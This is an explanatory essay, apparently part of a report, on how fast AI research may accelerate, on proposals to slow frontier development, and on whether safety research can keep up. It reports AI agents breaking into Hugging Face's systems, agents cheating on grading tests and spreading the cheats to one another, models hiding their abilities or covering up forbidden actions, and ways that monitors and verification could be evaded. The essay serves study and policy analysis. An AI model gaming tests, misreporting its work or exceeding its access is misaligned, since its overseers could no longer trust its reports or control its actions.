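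The same article describes a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, losing 40% of labor slows research about as much as losing a 1.3x speed-up, and losing 30% of computing power about as much as losing a 1.2x speed-up. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest a much smaller effect on overall progress than Anthropic's polls do.

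OpenAI's measure of results also shows a modest change. On its internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Unlike METR's, this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. An average over more than a year could also miss a recent acceleration. Still, these figures show no sign that the rate of progress has doubled, even though agents' working time per researcher increased elevenfold, from half a workday to 5.7 workdays a day.

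### Why skeptics cite OpenAI's data

Naam doubts an explosion partly because of OpenAI's data, in which agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

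Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who already knows the software may be up to ten times as fast. Real tasks are also less tidy than benchmark tasks, which need answers that a computer can check. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon close even a large gap. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would disappear in about 20 months. But he finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than this between June and October, so the gap was widening.

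The choice of an 80% success rate matters a great deal, since the company's data also show agents succeeding almost half the time on tasks of two to four hours. But in the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

These data are mainly evidence against full automation. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding, because METR attributes the acceleration mainly to AI assisting people.

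### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's result surprised many of those who follow AI research most closely. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR found acceleration because it was looking for it. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

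Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August 2026. At that rate, it would reach 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028, which is similar to Todd's dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

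OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the main limit on progress. A straight-line projection leaves this out, because it treats the last tasks as being as easy to automate as the first. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced in August. METR found no limit on algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to prevent further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But METR is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as it saw more data.

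A doubled pace could be the start of a hard takeoff or a one-time gain. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI has made it almost instant. Research would go about twice as fast, then stop accelerating until AI took over other work. If the pace instead doubled again every six months, the next two years would contain 15 years of progress at the old rate, compared with four years if it stayed at double.

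The two possibilities would be hard to tell apart at first. Six months from now, the pace would be twice the old rate in one case and four times in the other. METR's confidence interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and scores from only a few new models might not show which was right. The difference should be much clearer after a full year, but in the faster case the company would already have made three more years of progress.

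## Whether governments and companies could slow development in time

A slowdown would help only if governments and companies could arrange it before the most dangerous systems existed. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected several reasons to doubt that they could, and events in 2025 and 2026 have tested most of them.

### The objections of 2014

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were unlikely to regulate AGI over speculative long-term risks, because AGI had no clear definition and offered obvious benefits to many industries. Lawmakers have since avoided defining AGI by basing rules on things that are easier to identify. California's law uses the number of operations that go into training a model. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would base audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,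 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A ban on superintelligence still needs a definition of the term. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," and some people think existing models already do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of September 29 gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence." The order also told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. A definition broad enough to replace "artificial intelligence" would not help a regulator identify the dangerous systems.

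Some writers in the survey thought a country could hide AGI research more easily than nuclear weapons work, which needs large infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that cutting-edge research tends to need investments large enough for outsiders to detect. So far this is true of the leading companies. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. However, a company can hide what it does with its computers much more easily than it can hide the computers themselves.

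The survey's objection about defection has held up best. A country that continues while others stop could gain an enormous advantage, and James Miller expected most countries to break a treaty if they could do so in secret. He saw the same problem among companies, since each could reason that a rival would take any risk it declined. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation in July 2026, when leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but none could slow down alone without falling behind.

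Commitments to buy computing power also make pausing development harder. Anthropic reportedly cannot cancel about 80% of its commitments. If the company spread them evenly over ten years, it would owe about $800 million a week whether or not it was training a new model. It could recover some of that during a pause by using the chips to serve customers, but its shareholders would still have a reason to oppose a long pause.

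Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that rules might fail if developers privately considered the fears overblown. That is less of a problem now, because many developers have asked for help in slowing down. The remaining objection was that an "AGI Sputnik," an event that alerted the public, might leave too little time to negotiate a treaty. The closest thing to such an event so far happened in July 2026.

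### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents taking hacking tests at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models with fewer safeguards than usual.

Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on July 21. The company said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

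An unreleased internal research model did most of the damage, so a rule about releasing models would not have prevented it. The agents also finished their attack six days before OpenAI noticed anything. A more capable group of agents could do far more in that time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities grow quickly while alignment and security stay about the same. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he does not blame OpenAI alone and says less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

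OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter network limits, better isolation and more monitoring. It also paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

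Members of Congress reacted quickly but have not passed a law that would slow AI development. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. In September, another pair announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. The Frontier Act would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." But WLRN noted that the House had only one week of work left before the midterm elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax."

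The US government can act faster when it already has the necessary powers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cases show that governments can hold back a product within weeks, but this does not stop its developer from using the model internally to build the next one.

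The objection about a late Sputnik therefore remains strong. By early December, more than four months after the incident became public, the United States had a voluntary accord with six companies and had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it had no treaty to limit AI development. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues for starting arms control before a crisis, because restraint becomes much harder once military planners depend on a new capability. It describes a meeting in April 2026 at Asilomar, the California site where biologists discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The aim is for AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on limits before the usual institutions are ready.

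### The pacing letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signatories, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The number soon passed 1,200.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the letter's signatories ask the US government to help develop the technical and political tools that a future slowdown would need. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. They explain that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing everyone together.

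This modest request made the letter easier to sign. It also addresses the right problem if preparation takes years, since people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to build the tools. But governments and companies may still be unwilling to use them. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) went further, calling on all frontier companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it, without waiting for governments. Amodei thinks companies would need government support for some forms of coordination because of legal obstacles.

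### Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. He also proposed that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that these countries then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call for a slower pace.

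Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation on November 30. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before its release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
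- Every frontier company would have outside evaluators working inside it, as some banks have resident supervisors.
- A much more capable model could not help develop later frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop models that crossed certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved enough to match. Amodei does not say what the thresholds should be.

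The waiting period sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, the time one round of AI improvement takes. If every round must include a 90-day wait, there can be at most about four rounds a year, however fast the AI works. But the wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades. Fourteen upgrades of 5% each would nearly double a model's efficiency. To prevent this, regulators would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The wait also doesn't limit how much a model can improve in one round, so the capability thresholds would still be needed to guard against a very large jump.

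Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, shorter than the 60 to 90 days in Dario Amodei's legal proposal. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that Claude would reach a critical level of capability six generations after full recursive self-improvement starts. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. Under Häggström's assumption, Amodei's legal proposal could provide that much time, but Anthropic's experiment could not.

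Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The delay shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals, but the size of its lead limits how often it can do so.

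A similar calculation applies to countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies had to wait, and each wait delayed them by its full length, the waits would use up that lead after two to six generations. He therefore wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to data centers abroad while seeking cooperation on safety. These restrictions could preserve the lead for longer but might make China less willing to cooperate.

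Others reject the plan because it does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's demand for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control." Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that he believes companies can build it safely. MIRI, whose draft agreement would halt development worldwide, disputes that anyone knows how to build it safely.

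### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry has shaped the rules to serve itself. Large companies can often gain from strict regulation because they can afford it and new competitors cannot. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, but a company with $50 million in revenue would spend all of it.

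Amodei's essays, written before Sacks's remark, contain several answers to it. His proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so small firms would not pay these costs. States could impose stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for the harm they caused. The waiting period would also most affect the companies with the best models, including his own.

These answers deal with small companies better than with ambitious ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier companies let the leading companies write the requirements for joining them. He also objects that Amodei offers no safeguard against the officials who would control the off switch, a danger Chan and colleagues also raised.

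In September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." His objection conflicts with Sacks's, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect their position. Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on details it leaves open, above all who sets the thresholds and who chooses the testers. Even a self-interested proposal could slow a takeoff, so the charge of capture is a better reason to change those details than to reject the waiting period.

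### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The one-page document has four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure someone fixes the problems.

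On December 3 the White House announced dates for these steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, about three months after signing, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees review their compliance by that same January date.

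Trump described the accord as "morally binding," but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties or means of enforcement. The accord also leaves open who will choose the auditors and which standards they will apply. The text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

The accord could reveal problems like the Hugging Face incident sooner, since it specifically covers models that enter other computer systems in unintended ways. But no Chinese developer signed it, and it does not limit the speed of development, so a company could meet every deadline and still automate its research as fast as possible.

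Turning such commitments into enforceable rules would take more than a vote in Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation in June. It found that the proposal was much more specific about replacing state laws than about how to measure dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. Most of what the proposed system needed to work did not exist yet.

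### What inspectors could check

Companies and countries are more likely to slow down if they can confirm that their rivals are doing the same. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to check compliance before anyone signs an agreement, and cite two studies from July 2025 on how to do it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, which could record how a chip's owner uses it. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, so that inspectors need not trust the chips' maker. The other three depend on people, for example through programs that protect and reward whistleblowers.

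Several imperfect layers of detection can work well together. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it only about 1.6% of the time. But a secret data center would have no monitored chips, so the three hardware layers would fail together, and the three that depend on people would miss it 12.5% of the time. Inspectors therefore need to find the chips before they can rely on devices attached to them.

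Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology. But Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the verification devices. *AI 2040*, whose Plan A depends on such equipment, estimates that developing it will take one or two years. Governments would then have to install it in data centers and agree on what inspectors may see.

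Evaluators inside companies can start sooner. Amodei calls placing them there the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, because they can observe how a company trains and uses its models. METR needed only 11 weeks for its inspection at Anthropic, but the company was allowed to redact most of the evidence, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept an inspection on those terms.

The 2014 survey describes a proposal by Carl Shulman that might protect such secrets. AI inspectors could examine everything and report only whether someone had broken the treaty. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors, which is difficult while AI systems still cheat on tests and misreport their own work.

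### Why limits on computing power are weakening

Many proposed rules depend on computing power because chips are physical objects that governments can count. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation a model needs. In September 2025, California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that would have needed 10²⁷ operations that month would need only 10²⁶ about 15 months later, so by December 2026 a developer could train it without exceeding the threshold. With threefold annual gains, this would take about 25 months.

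Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only to models above that threshold would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute were usually too high, so outsiders could not easily tell which models exceeded it.

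Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but to keep up with sixfold annual gains they would have to divide it by about 200 over three years, to below 5 × 10²³. The rule would then cover many more developers, including some with weak models and inefficient methods.

Software also makes the feedback loop faster. Chan and colleagues explain that a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. A freeze on new chips would therefore stop the slower hardware loop first, while software improvements continued on existing machines.

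Limits on computing power could still help slow development if they covered all of a company's research instead of single training runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though nobody has settled whether automated researchers could make up for running fewer experiments.

Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. These would not become outdated as algorithms improved, but a developer can measure a model's abilities only after at least partly training it. By then the dangerous model may already exist inside the company. Testing at intervals during training would reduce this problem if the tests were reliable and the model did not hide its abilities.

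### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries cannot agree to slow down, they might force one another to. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that one country's superintelligence would threaten all the others. The country could use it to dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone might suffer. A rival that saw such a project approaching success would therefore have a strong reason to stop it. It could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training process and, if those failed, attack the data centers physically. A government that expected this response would have little reason to start the project. To make this deterrent more stable, they suggest clarifying which actions would provoke which responses and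 building data centers far from cities.

Threatening to sabotage an AI project is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence, because the sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so its threat still works if it detects the attack late. Suppose a government needs two months to detect a project, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives four months after the superhuman AI researcher, so the sabotage would come just as the project succeeded.

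Progress through software is harder to detect, because a breakthrough in algorithms requires no new building that a satellite could photograph. An attack on a data center would not destroy a model if its owner had stored a copy elsewhere, though the owner would still need other chips to run it.

A government could save time by preparing its cyberattacks in advance and acting on an earlier event, such as the full automation of AI research, but it would have weaker evidence. Companies automate research gradually and mostly in private, so the government could mistake ordinary progress for the start of a takeoff. According to the 2014 survey, Miller had warned that a country losing the race might even launch a nuclear first strike. The faster governments expect a takeoff to be, the more reason they have to strike early, so the prospect of a fast takeoff makes deterrence more dangerous as well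 as less reliable.

Sabotage might still work in a slower takeoff, when intelligence agencies have years to follow a project and governments have time to negotiate between one threat and the next. Chan and colleagues advise countries to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter one another from scaling up automated AI research.

### How early each measure must start

The table shows how long each measure would take to have its first real effect after the decision to use it. The last column assumes a six-month takeoff for which nobody has prepared. The times for laws, treaties and sabotage are rough judgments because no country has yet used any of them to slow a takeoff.

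| Measure | Lead time | Basis for the estimate | Ready in a six-month takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company delays its own training | Days to weeks | OpenAI's partial pause; Anthropic's six-week delay | Yes, but rivals may continue |
| A government holds back a release under existing powers | Days to weeks | US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 | Yes, but internal use may continue |
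| Outside auditors under a voluntary accord | About three months | White House accord, from signing to the deadline for hiring auditors | Yes, at companies that cooperate |
| Evaluators inside companies | Two to three months for first findings | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | Yes, at companies that cooperate |
| A waiting period required by law | One to three years | EU AI Act, with more than two years between adoption and enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Only with emergency legislation |
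| Legal limits based on capability | At least as long as a waiting period | Tests, thresholds and assessors mostly do not exist yet | Unlikely |
| Monitoring devices for AI chips | One to two years, plus installation | Estimate by the authors of *AI 2040* | No |
| An international treaty with inspections | Several years | Time for negotiation and for building the monitoring system | No |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Months or years to gain intelligence and access, then days or weeks to attack | No public precedent against an AI project | Unlikely |

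## Whether safety research can keep pace with capabilities

Technical safeguards also take time to develop, and researchers must finish them before anyone builds the systems that need them. Suppose the remaining safety research would take five years at today's pace, and developers would need six years to build the first AI that requires it. The safeguards would be ready a year early. But if AI made capability research five times as fast and safety research only three times as fast, the dangerous system would arrive after about 14 months and the safeguards after 20.

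To have the safeguards ready in time for this faster takeoff, researchers would need to have done about 17 months of the work beforehand, or AI would have to make safety research slightly more than four times as fast. If AI sped up both safety and capabilities research fivefold, the safeguards would still be ready first, but only by about ten weeks.

### AI that does safety research

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave AI agents an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI more intelligent than they are. A student that simply copied its teacher would copy the mistakes as well. The aim is for the student to work out what the teacher was trying to show, and the measure of success is how much of the gap between them it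 closes:

Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the best possible score is 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a test about which chatbot replies people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing their findings and code with each other. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. One agent's method trained the strong model on only the half of the examples whose teacher labels best fitted patterns the model had already formed. That method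 alone scored 0.75.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. At eight hours a day, they would have worked 112 hours combined, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But agent hours cost only $22 each, and a company could run thousands of agents at once.

It is less clear how useful the discoveries are elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, though the coding score was still twice the human result. The second-best method helped with mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic's researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They may have adapted the method poorly, but they also think the agents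 tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they are given.

The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether a program worked, but it ran the program and used the result instead. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating ideas to designing tests that agents can improve on without gaming.

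In August, Anthropic released a follow-up in which agents trained models to correct common failures such as deception. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, which makes the work safer to automate. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous when they work on problems people cannot judge well, because the researchers' errors may go unnoticed. Supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors is one such problem. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training could produce agents able to judge this work, but the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that they have not yet found that solution.

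### Why the risks may grow faster

Capabilities research has many clear measures of success. For example, a developer can run a new algorithm to see whether it makes training cheaper. It is much harder to find out whether a model would behave well if it had the power to take over, because nobody can safely run that test. Automated researchers make the fastest progress on tasks whose results they can score, so the same number of them may achieve more in capabilities than in safety.

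Some safeguards also depend on physical work, as Chan and colleagues point out about vaccines. Suppose making and delivering a vaccine takes six months. If designing a dangerous virus takes two years, people can be vaccinated against one before the next appears. If AI cuts the design time to two weeks, a dozen more could appear before the first vaccine reached anyone, even if AI designed that vaccine instantly. Training inspectors and building secure data centers take time in the same way.

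Automation could also damage safety research. If people take less part in AI development, they may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. If the same AI were doing the safety research, it might corrupt the tests of those successors too.

Safety research could still keep pace with capabilities. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up this research, and that it might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Researchers would then have powerful AI assistants before they faced a generally superhuman system.

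### Whether training produces good behavior

In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy expected external constraints on an AI to gain time at best, and hoped that its design would keep it safe in the long term. Developers now try to instill good behavior mainly through training.

Some researchers think safety research is keeping pace better than expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (March 2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Language models learn much about human values from human writing, so developers don't have to write those values down. Progress has also come in small steps, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards along with their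 models.

These reassessments came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They also depend partly on models acting on what they understand, which is separate from understanding it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents would follow a rule they were given after seeing other agents break it. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

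Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The only way to pass was to write code that exploited the test, which the instructions forbade. In some of the 17 experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. In others, each agent could see the code of six neighbors in a network of 256 agents.

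| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate had submitted work | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
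| On a new problem, after starting the earlier one with an empty record | 32% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |

The 33% is surprising because these agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced the cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

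The cheating likely spread both because the label "accepted" may work as permission and because a teammate's code shows how to cheat. The reviewer experiment supports the second explanation. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

Warnings helped more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

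The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The habit did not always last. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

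Even so, the experiments matter for automated safety research because Wen and colleagues' agents also read one another's findings and code. A shortcut that one agent discovered could spread to the rest before a person noticed it, and testing each agent alone could miss the problem.

The security startup Gray Swan has compared how often different companies' models cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates from 25 scenarios:

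| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low rates show that developers can make cheating rare in at least some tests. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan saying that developers should aim for very close to 0%, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If each chance carried an independent risk of 0.8%, an agent with 100 chances would be more likely than not to cheat at least once. At 4.1%, it would almost certainly do so. The high rates also matter, because one company's success at training honest models does not protect anyone from another company's models.

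Claude Opus 5.5 had a perfect record in Vaid's experiments but not in Gray Swan's, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Neither test can show how a model would behave if it were capable enough to recognize every test and had a reason to pass.

### Interpretability

If good behavior in tests is not enough, researchers could look for bad intentions inside the model. For several years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and showing how the parts work together. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

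Researchers had struggled to fully explain how AI models work. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as "cat," but did not find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, including one in a very small model that seemed to represent God. But methods that worked on small models often failed on large ones, and different teams produced different maps of the concepts in the same model. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to text logically unrelated to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually did at least as well.

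Lindsey's reasons for the change mostly concern present needs. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Developers also want to catch such behavior as it happens and to predict how a change in training will affect a model. Frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which makes it more urgent to have tools that examine their internals.

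Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one promising method for translating the long lists of numbers that represent what a model is processing into text that a person can read. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools like this, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), describes how Google DeepMind made a similar change to Anthropic's a year earlier, moving from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems.

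The older ambition may still succeed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence and that most neurons in large models have one main function, with a preliminary estimate of about 90% for one model. Some people at OpenAI saw this as a historic breakthrough. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers it an important advance but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have to work out how billions of connections combine to produce a plan.

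### Two readings of the evidence

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, judges current models to be low-risk but puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). These judgments are consistent because a model that cheats on a programming test can do only limited harm if it can't resist being switched off, whereas the same behavior in a superintelligent system could be fatal. Hubinger's view implies that most of the risk comes from systems that do not exist yet.

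Christiano, who expects a high risk of takeover within three years, calls the available fixes "promising but partial." Rob Wiblin, who introduced his lectures for 80,000 Hours, summarizes Christiano's view more strongly, saying that none of the fixes can be relied on yet. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* quotes Christiano saying that training models on people's ratings "will probably break down at some point." His organization, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative. He puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

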